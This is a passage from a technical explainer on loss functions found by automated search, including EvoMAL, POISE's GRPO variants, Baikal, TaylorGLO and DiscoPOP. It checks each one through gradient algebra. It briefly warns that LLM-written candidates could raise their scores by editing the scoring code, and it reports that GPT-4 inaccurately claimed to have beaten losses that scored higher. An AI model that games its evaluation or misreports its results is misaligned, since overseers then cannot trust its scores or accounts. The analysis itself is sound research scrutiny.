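2. It places an adjustable weight, initially close to 1, on every edge of the tree. Squared error becomes $(w_3(w_1y-w_2f))^2$.
3. It tunes these weights over 250 updates, each time differentiating through one training step and then resetting the model.
4. It minimises the loss directly over a batch of predictions, with no network involved. If the predictions get no better, the loss receives the worst possible score. A loss also skips training if its gradients have nearly the same sizes as those of an earlier candidate.
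5. It trains a network for 500 steps on each remaining loss and records the error rate.

Only about a quarter of the trees reach the last step. Raymond and colleagues report that a search on small colour photographs took 1.7 GPU days on average. The earlier method that found Baikal took about 171 GPU days and used a second evolutionary search to tune each formula's constants.

The tuned weights are as much a part of the objective as the formula. With $w_1=1.05$ and $w_2=1$, the "squared error" above is lowest when the prediction is 5% larger than the label. Raymond and colleagues leave the weights out of the formulas they print, which can make a formula misleading. One of their classification losses is printed as $y^3+f^3+fy^2+f^2y$. If every weight were 1 and there were two classes, the total loss would be $2-2p+4p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This is lowest at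 $p=0.25$, so a model trained on it would learn to favour the wrong answer. The tuned weights presumably prevent this, but readers can't tell from the printed formula.

EvoMAL's losses usually beat cross-entropy, though by less than earlier work reported. Raymond and colleagues suspect that part of the earlier gains came from comparing against poorly tuned baselines. Doubling a loss has the same effect on gradient descent as doubling the step size, so a search can appear to find a better loss when it has only found a better step size. When Raymond and colleagues tuned the step size on one network, EvoMAL's advantage shrank but remained.

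Losses found on a ten-class set of photographs were then used to train networks on a similar set with 100 classes. With ResNet-18, the error rate was 24.7% for cross-entropy, 23.3% for EvoMAL's formulas and 60.0% for ML3's neural loss. This suggests that formulas transfer better than neural losses. But the gap may also come from how the losses were chosen, because EvoMAL selected its formulas on 500-step training runs, while ML3 tuned its loss network only on the result of a single step. On two of the seven networks tested, cross-entropy did better than all the learned losses.

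### Program code written by a language model

Code can express anything the other forms can, including conditions, loops and stored values. Random edits usually break code, so a language model proposes the changes. The search that found DiscoPOP works this way, and later systems have added to the procedure.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) gives a language model an earlier program, several others for inspiration, and their scores. The model edits the program, rewrites it, or combines it with another. If the new code is very similar to code the system already has, a second language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The system then runs the new program, scores it, and stores the result with any written feedback for later prompts. The language model may change only marked parts of the code, and the system rejects edits elsewhere. In a search over losses, the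 scoring code must be protected, or a candidate could raise its score by changing how the score is computed.

Sygkounas and colleagues let a language model write whole update procedures for reinforcement learning, each built around a loss. About two thirds of new candidates come from rewriting one component of a parent, and the rest from combining two parents. The search is more likely to pick a second parent whose code differs from the first, because combining two near-copies would produce another near-copy. Each candidate is tested in 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks, and a generation takes about 30 hours on four GPUs.

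The choice of language model made a large difference. On a scale where 1 is the top reference score, the best candidates reached 0.65 to 0.69 when GPT-5.2 wrote the code and 0.37 to 0.47 when Claude 4.5 Opus did, with two searches for each. The meta-objective uses only the highest return an agent reaches at any point in training, so it doesn't penalize an update rule that reaches a high return and then collapses.

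ShinkaEvolve's search for a load-balancing loss started from a much narrower problem. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Without some correction, the router may send most tokens to the same experts. As *OLMoE* (2024) explains, the standard remedy adds a small extra loss, which up to a constant factor is

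$$L_{\text{balance}}=\sum_i f_iP_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the probability the router gives it. The token counts have no useful gradient, so training acts through $P_i$, and the slope with respect to $P_i$ is simply $f_i$. The loss therefore lowers the probability of busy experts, but it has zero slope for an expert that receives no tokens. That expert gains only when the others lose.

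Lange and colleagues started from this loss and ran the search for 30 iterations. The resulting loss kept the standard one and added a term for under-used experts, which addresses this weakness. Because the new term is added to a familiar loss, an engineer can work out its purpose and test it separately.

It is not known whether any frontier developer has trained a released model on an objective found by automated search. The published searches described here trained small research models and simulated agents.

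### POISE: a search for better GRPO variants

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, ran one of the fuller searches over training objectives for a language model. Their system, POISE, starts from GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method for problems with checkable answers. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

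$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_j r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j(r_j-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting the size of each update and penalising distance from a reference model. If one answer in eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

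POISE used Gemini 3 Pro to propose changes, write the code, check it against the proposal and analyse the training run afterwards. It stored everything, including a written diagnosis of each failure, for use in later proposals. It tested each candidate by training a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 problems. The score was a weighted average over six benchmarks, with weights of 0.2 each for the competition problem sets AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and 0.15 for each of the other four.

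The search evaluated 64 algorithms, counting GRPO itself. About two dozen beat GRPO, and the worst scored 14.1. The best one descends from GRPO through this line:

| Algorithm | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Starting point | 47.8 |
| RF-GRPO | Limits very large advantages; pulls the model towards the reference when a whole group fails | 48.1 |
| BN-GRPO | Scales advantages by the whole batch instead of the group | 44.2 |
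| AV-GRPO | "Analytic-variance" scaling, a stricter format penalty and a smaller bonus for varied output | 50.9 |
| VM-AV-GRPO | Leaves badly formatted answers out of the group statistics | 52.5 |

POISE keeps some weak candidates as parents if they seem likely to lead to better ones. Its best algorithm descends from one that scored well below the baseline. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the parent with the best eventual descendant was not the highest-scoring one at the time.

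Xia and colleagues credit much of the improvement to analytic-variance scaling, which divides by $\sqrt{\frac1G\sum r_i^2-\mu^2}$. This equals GRPO's $\sigma$, because the variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. As printed, the new scaling differs from GRPO's only in using a minimum value instead of $\varepsilon$. It does undo BN-GRPO's batch scaling, but the gain over GRPO must come from that minimum, the format penalty, the smaller bonus, something inherited from earlier variants, or chance. Xia and colleagues say that several changes contributed together and that their explanations are hypotheses.

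The final step, validity masking, is a substantive change. Under AV-GRPO, a correctly formatted but wrong answer could get a positive advantage just because badly formatted answers lowered the group's average. VM-AV-GRPO computes the average over correctly formatted answers only and gives the rest a fixed penalty.

It also makes two changes that aren't reflected in its name. It adds small constants to the counts of right and wrong answers, so a group in which every answer is wrong no longer has zero advantages. With constants of 1 and eight properly formatted wrong answers, each gets an advantage of about −0.33. In another branch, POISE had attributed model drift to this kind of uniform penalty. The algorithm also divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's relative length, within limits, so a wrong answer of twice the average length gets half the penalty, which matters to anyone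 training a model to give concise answers.

About 70% of the improvement in the weighted score comes from five additional solved problems on AIME 2025. The benchmark has 30 problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct, so the rise from 26.7% to 43.3% means 13 solved problems instead of 8. POISE chose the best variant by the same score that Xia and colleagues report, and they report no repeat runs. If repeated runs of GRPO varied with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 63 would on average score about 4.7 points above the mean by luck alone, roughly the gain they found. They did not measure that variation, so the result shows that POISE can find working variants but not how much better the best one is.

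Other branches used different methods to learn from failure. FA-GRPO gives fixed penalties when every answer in a group fails, and scored 49.9. Its successor ranks the failed answers by how uncertain the model was while writing them, and scored 49.0.

Xia and colleagues also asked POISE, in plain language, for algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy. Six of ten candidates shortened them, but one made them more than twice as long. The best, DACE-GRPO, rewards brevity only among correct answers, and does so more strongly on problems the model usually solves. It cut the average answer from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7.

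### How the forms compare

Goldie and colleagues compared neural networks, formulas fitted to the trained networks, and code written by a language model. The tasks included replacing part of a reinforcement-learning loss (the drift function) and replacing the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. They left out evolving formulas directly because it takes too many training runs; one earlier search had evaluated 30,000 candidates.

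| Form | Extra training runs needed | Speed of search | Interpretability | Handles many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Many | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Formula fitted to the network | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Badly |
| Code from a language model | Few | Fast | Good | Moderately |

For the drift function, the language model's code did worst on the tasks used in the search and best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues expected this, since the code stayed close to PPO, the standard method it started from. For a simple optimiser with eight inputs, the code did best everywhere, helped by a step size tuned separately for each task. When they gave a non-recurrent optimiser many more inputs, both the code and the fitted formulas failed badly, and only neural networks made good use of the extra inputs. For one further task, they could not use the language model because they had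 no suitable program to start from. They ran each search only once, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

Goldie and colleagues found that turning a network into a formula was unlikely to improve performance, which also seems to contradict the evidence of Raymond and colleagues, whose formulas transferred better than neural losses. But the two studies chose formulas differently. EvoMAL keeps a formula because models train well on it, while Goldie and colleagues chose formulas for how closely they copied a network, so each formula could reproduce the network's faults.

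The interpretability ratings are subjective, and Goldie and colleagues rate code highly partly because the language model explains each proposal in plain words. The analytic-variance scaling in POISE also came with a clear explanation, but two lines of algebra show that the scaling barely changes GRPO. The main advantage of code and formulas is that people can check them this way. With many inputs, the only form that worked well in these tests was the one nobody can read, so an engineer who needs to check the objective should limit its inputs before the search begins.

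## Reading a loss through its gradient

When a loss depends on only one or two quantities, an engineer can check it with a page of algebra before training. The engineer examines the slope of the loss, because that is all gradient descent uses. Classification losses are good first examples, because most depend only on the label and the probability the model gives to each class.

### Why the loss value misleads

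Adding a constant to a loss changes its values but not the updates, so a loss of 0.3 under one formula isn't necessarily better than a loss of 5 under another.

Two losses with the same minimum can still train a model differently. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, both $-\log p$ and $(1-p)^2$ are lowest at $p=1$. At $p=0.01$, where the model is confidently wrong, the first has a slope of −100 and the second a slope of −1.98, so training corrects the mistake about 50 times as strongly under the first loss.

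The slope with respect to $p$ still has to pass through the model's last layer. This layer gives each class a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one score lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the chain rule gives

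$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_T}=p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_T}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_N}\right)$$

where $T$ is the correct class and $N$ is any one of the wrong classes. Only the difference between the two slopes matters. If a loss pushes all the probabilities up or down equally, the softmax cancels the push.

### The procedure

1. Write the loss as a function of one or two quantities, usually the probability $p$ of the correct label.
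2. Differentiate it, first with respect to $p$ and then with respect to the raw score.
3. Find the sign of the slope where training starts. An untrained classifier with $n$ classes gives each about $1/n$, and the slope there should be negative so that training raises $p$.
4. Find every point where the slope is zero. Training settles where the slope changes from negative to positive as $p$ rises, and moves away from points where it changes from positive to negative.
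5. Find the size of the slope as $p$ approaches 0 and 1.
6. Change each hyperparameter and see how the earlier answers move.

The same steps work for losses on preference pairs, which depend on a different quantity.

### Baikal, worked through

With $y_i$ for the label and $p_i$ for the prediction, the Baikal loss that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen found in 2019 is

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_i-\frac{y_i}{p_i}\right]$$

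The first term covers every class, including the wrong ones, whereas cross-entropy takes the logarithm only for the correct class. With two classes, the wrong class has probability $1-p$, so

$$L(p)=\tfrac12\left[\frac1p-\log p-\log(1-p)\right]$$

$$L'(p)=\tfrac12\left[-\frac1{p^2}-\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}\right]=\frac{2p^2-1}{2p^2(1-p)}$$

The slope is zero when $2p^2=1$, which gives $p=1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so training makes a model that is 90% sure of the correct label less sure.

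Baikal's values are hard to interpret without the slope. The loss is 1.49 at its minimum and 1.69 when the model gives each class 50%. It is 2.81 when the model gives the correct label 99%, and about the same when the model gives the correct label only 25%, so the loss alone doesn't show which of these two models is right.

For $n$ classes, the slope with respect to the raw score of the correct class is

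$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_T}=p-\frac{1}{np}$$

which is zero at $p=1/\sqrt n$. With the ten digits on which the search ran, the minimum is at about 0.32, and each wrong digit gets about 0.08. The correct digit still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't suffer. But the stated probability is far too low, which means that Baikal is not a proper loss (one whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities). If an application sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a person, a network at Baikal's minimum would send all of them.

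Baikal also differs from cross-entropy at the extremes. As $p$ approaches 0, Baikal's slope with respect to the raw score grows without limit in size, while that of cross-entropy never exceeds $1/n$. Suppose an image of a 7 is mislabelled as a 1, and the network gives "1" a probability of 0.001. Baikal's slope is then −100 and that of cross-entropy is −0.1, so a mislabelled example can have a thousand times as much influence under Baikal.

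*Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2021) describes the loss as unstable because its gradients are infinite at zero training error. The slopes with respect to the probabilities are infinite there, but the slope with respect to the raw score only approaches $1-1/n$. The calculation fails if a program divides by the probability of a wrong class after rounding has turned it into zero. An engineer can avoid this by computing the slope from the simplified formula.

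### How Baikal's constants move its minimum

The 2019 search also produced BaikalCMA, a version of Baikal with six tuned constants. One of them multiplies $p_i$ inside the logarithm, which only adds a constant to the loss, so it has no effect on training. The rest combine into two numbers:

$$L=-\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_i-r\,\frac{y_i}{p_i}\right],\qquad c\approx2.69,\quad r\approx1.84$$

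The minimum is the positive solution of $np^2+(r-1)p-r=0$, so it depends on the ratio $r$ but not on the scale $c$, which acts like a step size. With two classes, $r=1$ gives Baikal's 0.71 and $r=1.84$ gives 0.77, which matches the minimum that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen read off their plot. The minimum approaches 1 as $r$ grows and 0.5 as $r$ shrinks to zero, where the model learns nothing about the label.

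### The 2019 results

The Baikal experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small networks on two easy image datasets. On handwritten digits, tuning Baikal's constants to produce BaikalCMA raised average test accuracy from 99.33% to 99.47%. Both losses outperformed cross-entropy by a wider margin early in training. After the 2,000 steps used to score candidates, accuracy on held-out images was 99.02% for BaikalCMA, 98.38% for Baikal and 97.00% for cross-entropy.

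Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also trained networks on smaller and smaller portions of the digits, and the advantage of both evolved losses grew as the data shrank. On the smallest portion, 5% of the images, many cross-entropy runs failed numerically, so the researchers had to repeat runs until five were complete. On small colour photographs, Baikal's advantage was greatest in short training runs.

Networks trained with BaikalCMA produce outputs that cluster further from 0 and 1 than those of networks trained with cross-entropy, which supports the idea that the evolved losses limit confidence. The improvement on small datasets is also consistent with this idea, because overfitting is worse when data are scarce.

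The slope at the start of training suggests a second explanation for the speed. With ten classes and $p=0.1$, the slope with respect to the raw score is −0.09 for cross-entropy, −0.9 for Baikal and about −4.5 for BaikalCMA, if the losses are implemented as written. All the digit networks used a step size of 0.01, so training with BaikalCMA was at first like training with cross-entropy at a step size of about 0.5. Comparing it with cross-entropy at several larger step sizes would have shown how much of the speed came from the steeper slope.

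### Pull and push in TaylorGLO losses

TaylorGLO, the method that searches over polynomial losses, allows a more general analysis because every candidate has the same form. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen split each weight update into a part that depends on the loss and a part that depends on the network:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma_k\,\nabla_\theta p_k,\qquad \gamma_k=-n\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_k}$$

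A positive $\gamma_k$ means the loss pushes the probability of class $k$ up. $\gamma_k$ is $y_k/p_k$ for cross-entropy, $2(y_k-p_k)$ for squared error, and $1/p_k+y_k/p_k^2$ for Baikal. $\gamma$ was then examined at the start of training, when all probabilities are about $1/n$, and at zero training error, when every prediction equals its label.

One of their examples is a loss that TaylorGLO found for AllCNN-C, a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. At the start of training, $\gamma$ is about −385.7 for the correct class and −387.1 for each wrong class. The loss raises the correct class's probability, even though both values seem to push every probability down, because the softmax cancels what they have in common and leaves a difference of about 1.3.

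The table applies the earlier formula to this loss and three others, assuming ten classes and equal scores for the wrong classes. A negative slope means that training raises the score of the correct class.

| Loss | Slope at $p=0.001$ | Slope at $p=0.1$ (start) | Slope at $p=0.9$ | Minimum at $p=$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 1 |
| Squared error | −0.0002 | −0.018 | −0.002 | 1 |
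| Baikal | −100 | −0.90 | +0.79 | 0.32 |
| TaylorGLO loss for AllCNN-C | −0.0016 | −0.012 | +1.12 | 0.11 |

With the coefficients as printed, the TaylorGLO loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 10.9% and each wrong class has 9.9%. It mostly penalises confidence in any class, with a small preference for the correct one. This is hard to guess from the results, because TaylorGLO raised AllCNN-C's accuracy to 92.71%. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so a network can classify most photographs correctly while its probabilities are almost uniform.

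During real training runs, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen calculated whether the loss pulled predictions towards the correct label or pushed them away, using 500 random training images at each pass through the data. Cross-entropy pulled the prediction towards the correct label for every image throughout training. The TaylorGLO loss also pulled towards the label at first, but later it pushed most predictions away from certainty. They also proved that zero training error does not attract a network trained with Baikal, because close to that point the push on the wrong classes dominates.

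This balance between fitting the labels and discouraging certainty is a form of regularisation, a change to training intended to reduce errors on new data even if it doesn't reduce errors on the training data. The algebra shows that the loss discourages certainty. Experiments are needed to find out whether this improves accuracy on new images, and the results can differ from one network to another.

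### Rejecting candidates before training

The slope at the start also gives a cheap way to discard bad candidates. If it is positive, training begins by making the correct label less likely. For the polynomial losses in the previous section, with coefficients $c_1$ to $c_6$ and centre $(a,b)$, the correct label rises from a uniform start only if

$$c_4+2c_5\left(\frac1n-b\right)+c_6(1-2a)>0$$

This is the condition $\gamma_T>\gamma_N$ at $p=1/n$. The other three coefficients don't affect it because their terms don't involve the label. A real network's initial probabilities are only roughly uniform, so a candidate very close to the boundary could fall on either side of it.

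Gonzalez and Miikkulainen derived a different rule, which classes a loss as untrainable if $\gamma_T<(n-1)\gamma_N$ at the start. The factor $n-1$ should not be there. With ten classes, squared error has $\gamma_T=1.8$ and $\gamma_N=-0.2$, so it passes the rule because 1.8 is not below −1.8. Subtracting $\frac1n\sum_k p_k$ from the loss lowers it by exactly 0.1, since the probabilities add up to 1, and changes no update. But it adds 1 to every $\gamma$, giving 2.8 and 0.8, and the rule then classes the loss as untrainable because 2.8 is below 7.2.

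The rule can also accept a loss it should reject. It accepts one with $\gamma_T=-20$ and $\gamma_N=-10$, although training on that loss would start by lowering the probability of the correct label.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen added the rule to the search and gave every rejected candidate a score of zero without training a network. On three of four set-ups, the final loss raised test accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points compared with a search without the rule, and on the fourth there was no significant difference. These gains are weak evidence for the rule, because each average came from ten networks trained on one chosen loss and so doesn't account for luck in the search. They also recommend doubling the number of candidates per generation from 20 to 40 when using the rule, and a larger population could improve the result by itself.

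### Label smoothing in learned losses

People were using label smoothing to reduce overconfidence in classifiers before automated search found a remedy. Label smoothing changes the targets in cross-entropy, replacing the 1 for the correct class with $1-\psi+\psi/n$ and the 0 for each wrong class with $\psi/n$, where $n$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $\psi=0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.91.

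Raymond and colleagues found that one of their evolved losses does something similar. For the correct class it is

$$L=\phi_0\,\big|\log(\phi_1 p)\big|$$

and the wrong classes contribute no slope. When $\phi_1=1$, this is cross-entropy multiplied by $\phi_0$. When $\phi_1$ is greater than 1, the logarithm reaches zero at $p=1/\phi_1$, before the model is certain. Below that point the slope with respect to $p$ is $-\phi_0/p$, and above it the slope is $+\phi_0/p$. With $\phi_1=1.1$, the reversal comes at $p=0.909$, almost exactly where label smoothing with $\psi=0.1$ has its minimum.

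They describe the behaviour of the two losses near zero training error as identical. The direction is the same, but the strength is not. Leaving out constant factors, the slope with respect to the raw score is $p-0.91$ for label smoothing and $\pm(1-p)$ for the learned loss:

| $p$ | Label smoothing | Learned loss, $\phi_1=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.92 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
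| 0.999 | +0.089 | +0.001 |

Label smoothing pushes back most strongly on the most confident predictions, where the learned loss has almost no gradient. Near the minimum, the slope of label smoothing shrinks to zero, while the slope of the learned loss jumps from negative to positive, so training with a fixed step size will tend to overshoot the learned loss's minimum in both directions. Label smoothing also pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, whereas the learned loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among them.

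Raymond and colleagues compared plots of the internal representations in a network trained on small photographs. Images of the same class formed tighter groups with label smoothing, and with the learned loss at $\phi_1=1.1$, than with plain cross-entropy. This supports the comparison between label smoothing and the learned loss, although the evidence is a visual inspection of plots from one network. In his thesis, Raymond used the learned loss to derive another by hand, sparse label smoothing regularisation. The computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of classes, because it uses only the correct class, but the softmax before it still has to cover every class.

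A reader would not have reached this result from the printed formulas. Two of the evolved losses are printed as $|\log\sqrt{yp}|$ and $|\log (yp)^2|$, apart from a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. For the correct class these equal $\tfrac12|\log p|$ and $2|\log p|$, so they are the same curve at different scales. Yet Raymond and colleagues describe the first as a variant of cross-entropy and the second as a loss that rises again for confident, correct predictions. The difference must come from the tuned weights, which the printed formulas omit.

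An automatic filter can miss the reversal too. EvoMAL's check for near-duplicates compares only the sizes of gradients, and the size of this loss's slope is $\phi_0/p$ whatever the value of $\phi_1$. The filter would therefore treat cross-entropy and the version that reverses at 0.909 as duplicates if they had the same $\phi_0$. To detect the reversal, it would also need to compare the signs of gradients, both at the start and at confident predictions.

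TaylorGLO's search can adopt label smoothing even though nobody included it as an option. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen proved that for any third-order TaylorGLO loss and any amount of smoothing, another set of coefficients gives the same updates without smoothing the labels. Smoothing changes the two curves that make up the loss, one for the correct class and one for the wrong classes, but both remain cubic polynomials. On ten classes, the position of Baikal's minimum corresponds to smoothing with $\psi=0.76$, a very large amount.

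Raymond concludes that neither flatter minima nor hidden changes in step size fully explain the gains from learned losses, and names label smoothing as one of the causes. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Raymond and colleagues found that learned losses led to flatter minima than cross-entropy on AllCNN-C but sharper ones on AlexNet, even though they improved accuracy on both.

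If label smoothing accounts for much of the gain, an engineer can get that part from cross-entropy by setting one number, without a search. A discovered classification loss should therefore have to beat cross-entropy trained with a tuned step size and a tuned amount of smoothing. The main comparisons for Baikal and EvoMAL used cross-entropy without smoothing.

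## A worked inspection: a preference loss written by a language model

DiscoPOP, the preference loss that Lu and colleagues singled out from their search with GPT-4, shows why an engineer should check the slope of even a one-line formula. The loss's slope at the start of training has the opposite sign to that of an ordinary preference loss.

### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a software tool that trains on such pairs, gives the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen response and "green" as the rejected one. Training starts with two copies of a model. One copy learns, and the other, the reference model, stays fixed. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probabilities that the two copies give to a response $y$ after the prompt.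 The log-ratio margin compares the chosen response $y_w$ with the rejected response $y_l$:

$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" 40% and "green" 20%, and the trained model gives them 50% and 10%. Then $\rho=\log1.25+\log2$, or about 0.92. The two models start identical, so every pair starts at $\rho=0$.

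The DPO loss has a derivation. Suppose the designer wants responses that earn a high reward $r(y)$ and charges the model $\beta$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference. The best model for that aim is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Both responses share the same $Z$, so their rewards differ by exactly $\beta\rho$. The Bradley-Terry model of choice supposes that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy, then gives

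$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)=\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$$

With $x=\beta\rho$, the slope is $-1/(1+e^x)$. It is −0.5 at the start and negative everywhere, so training always pushes the margin up, and pushes hardest on the pairs the model gets most wrong.

Replacing $\log(1+e^{-x})$ with another curve gives a different preference loss. Squared error around a target margin gives IPO, and a straight line that flattens at zero gives SLiC. Lu and colleagues searched for a better curve.

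### How GPT-4 wrote the candidates

The first prompt contained the code and scores of four hand-written losses and the value of $\beta$, 0.05. GPT-4 had to reply with a thought, a name and a Python function. A program ran basic tests on the function and returned any error message so that GPT-4 could try again. Each working candidate was then used to train a model with seven billion parameters on about 7,000 pairs, which took half an hour on eight GPUs. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. GPT-4 therefore both wrote the losses and judged the models trained on them. At this rate, training on the roughly 100 candidates took about 400 GPU hours.

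The log of one run shows that GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to its formulas. After its first proposal scored 7.71, GPT-4 wrote that it had beaten two of the starting losses, both of which had scored higher (7.88 and 7.84). Its second proposal subtracted an "adaptive margin" from $\rho$.

$$m=\big|\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big|-\big|\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big|$$

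GPT-4 suggested that this might penalise confident mistakes more heavily. But when both models give the chosen response the higher probability, the absolute values change nothing, so $m=\rho$ and the difference is zero. The loss is then constant, so these pairs contribute no gradient. The candidate scored 7.52, below all four starting losses, and this algebra would have ruled it out before training.

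Lu and colleagues list seven of the best candidates. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of these on the score used in the search, but they chose it because it did consistently well on other tasks and had an unusual shape.

### The slope of DiscoPOP

With $x=\beta\rho$ and $\tau=0.05$, the loss is

$$f(x)=(1-w)\log(1+e^{-x})+w\,e^{-x},\qquad w=\sigma(x/\tau)$$

It blends the DPO curve with an exponential one, and the weight $w$ moves from the first to the second as the margin rises. Both curves slope downwards everywhere, so it is natural to assume that the blend does too. Differentiating shows otherwise:

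$$f'(x)=-\frac{1-w}{1+e^{x}}-w\,e^{-x}+\frac{w(1-w)}{\tau}\Big[e^{-x}-\log(1+e^{-x})\Big]$$

The first two terms are the slopes of the two curves. The third arises because $w$ depends on $x$. At $x=0$ the three terms are −0.25, −0.5 and +1.534, which sum to about +0.784. Descent therefore begins by lowering $\rho$, which makes the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one.

The third term is large because the exponential curve lies above the DPO curve (1 against 0.69 at $x=0$) and the weight shifts from the lower curve to the higher one within a narrow band around zero. This shift makes the loss rise. If the code treated $w$ as a constant when computing gradients, the slope at the start would be −0.75, which is in the right direction and steeper than DPO's.

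Lu and colleagues don't print this derivative, but it follows from their formula, as do the slopes below.

| $x$ | $\rho$ at $\beta=0.05$ | DPO slope | DiscoPOP slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| −0.25 | −5 | −0.56 | −0.51 |
| −0.119 | −2.4 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.78 |
| 0.072 | 1.4 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 20 | −0.27 | −0.37 |

The loss has a local minimum of about 0.786 at $x=-0.119$ and a local maximum of about 0.878 at $x=0.072$. Every pair starts between them, with a loss of about 0.847. Gradient descent on one pair alone would move it to the minimum, where $\rho$ is −2.4 and the odds between the two responses have shifted about 11-fold towards the rejected one. Beyond the maximum, the loss doesn't fall below its value at the minimum until $\rho$ reaches about 4.8.

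We can compare the first update exactly, because the loss has the same slope for every pair at that point. DiscoPOP's gradient is −1.57 times DPO's, so its first step is a larger DPO step with every preference label swapped. The loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows beyond the hump, so it is hard to predict from the shape alone where a long training run will end.

### Checking the paper's signs and code

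Sakana AI, where some of the researchers worked, announced that DiscoPOP had "surprising and counterintuitive features". Lu and colleagues report a non-convex segment, where the curve doesn't bend upwards as DPO's does, and "negative gradients" at $\rho=0$. Taken literally, the second phrase also describes DPO, whose slope at zero is negative, so it wouldn't be surprising. They may have meant the direction in which descent moves $\rho$, which is negative. In their appendix, they place a local minimum to the left of zero and a local maximum to the right, so DiscoPOP's slope at zero has to be positive.

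The appendix gives these two points as −2.3714 and 1.44012, which are values of $\rho$ at $\beta=0.05$, but it labels them as values of $\beta\rho$. At $\beta\rho=-2.3714$ the loss would be 2.46, not the 0.786 the paper reports.

Two printed versions of the formula in the paper also have sign errors. One has $w-1$ where the next line has $1-w$, which would make the loss fall without limit as the model favours the rejected response more strongly. The other, in the appendix, has $e^{x}$ instead of $e^{-x}$. Its minimum is near $x=-0.1$, so it would train the model to slightly favour the rejected response in every pair. The printed code and the reported loss values both match the formula used here.

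The code also differs from the formula in how it computes the weight: GPT-4 wrote $\sigma(\rho)$, not $\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)$. The two are identical at $\beta=0.05$, the only value used in the search, so no score could distinguish them. Lu and colleagues noticed the problem in five of their seven listed losses, one of which left out $\beta$ altogether. They rewrote the formulas and used the corrected versions when they varied $\beta$ in a later experiment. The table gives the slope at the start per unit of $\rho$.

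| $\beta$ | DPO | DiscoPOP, GPT-4's code | DiscoPOP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.005 | +0.069 | +0.008 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | +0.039 | +0.039 |
| 0.1 | −0.050 | +0.002 | +0.078 |
| 2.5 | −1.25 | −1.80 | +1.96 |

At $\beta=2.5$, the two versions push in opposite directions. GPT-4's version has another fault when $\beta$ is above 1. For pairs with very negative $\rho$, the exponential grows faster than the weight shrinks, so at $\beta=2.5$ and $\rho=-20$ the loss is about ten trillion.

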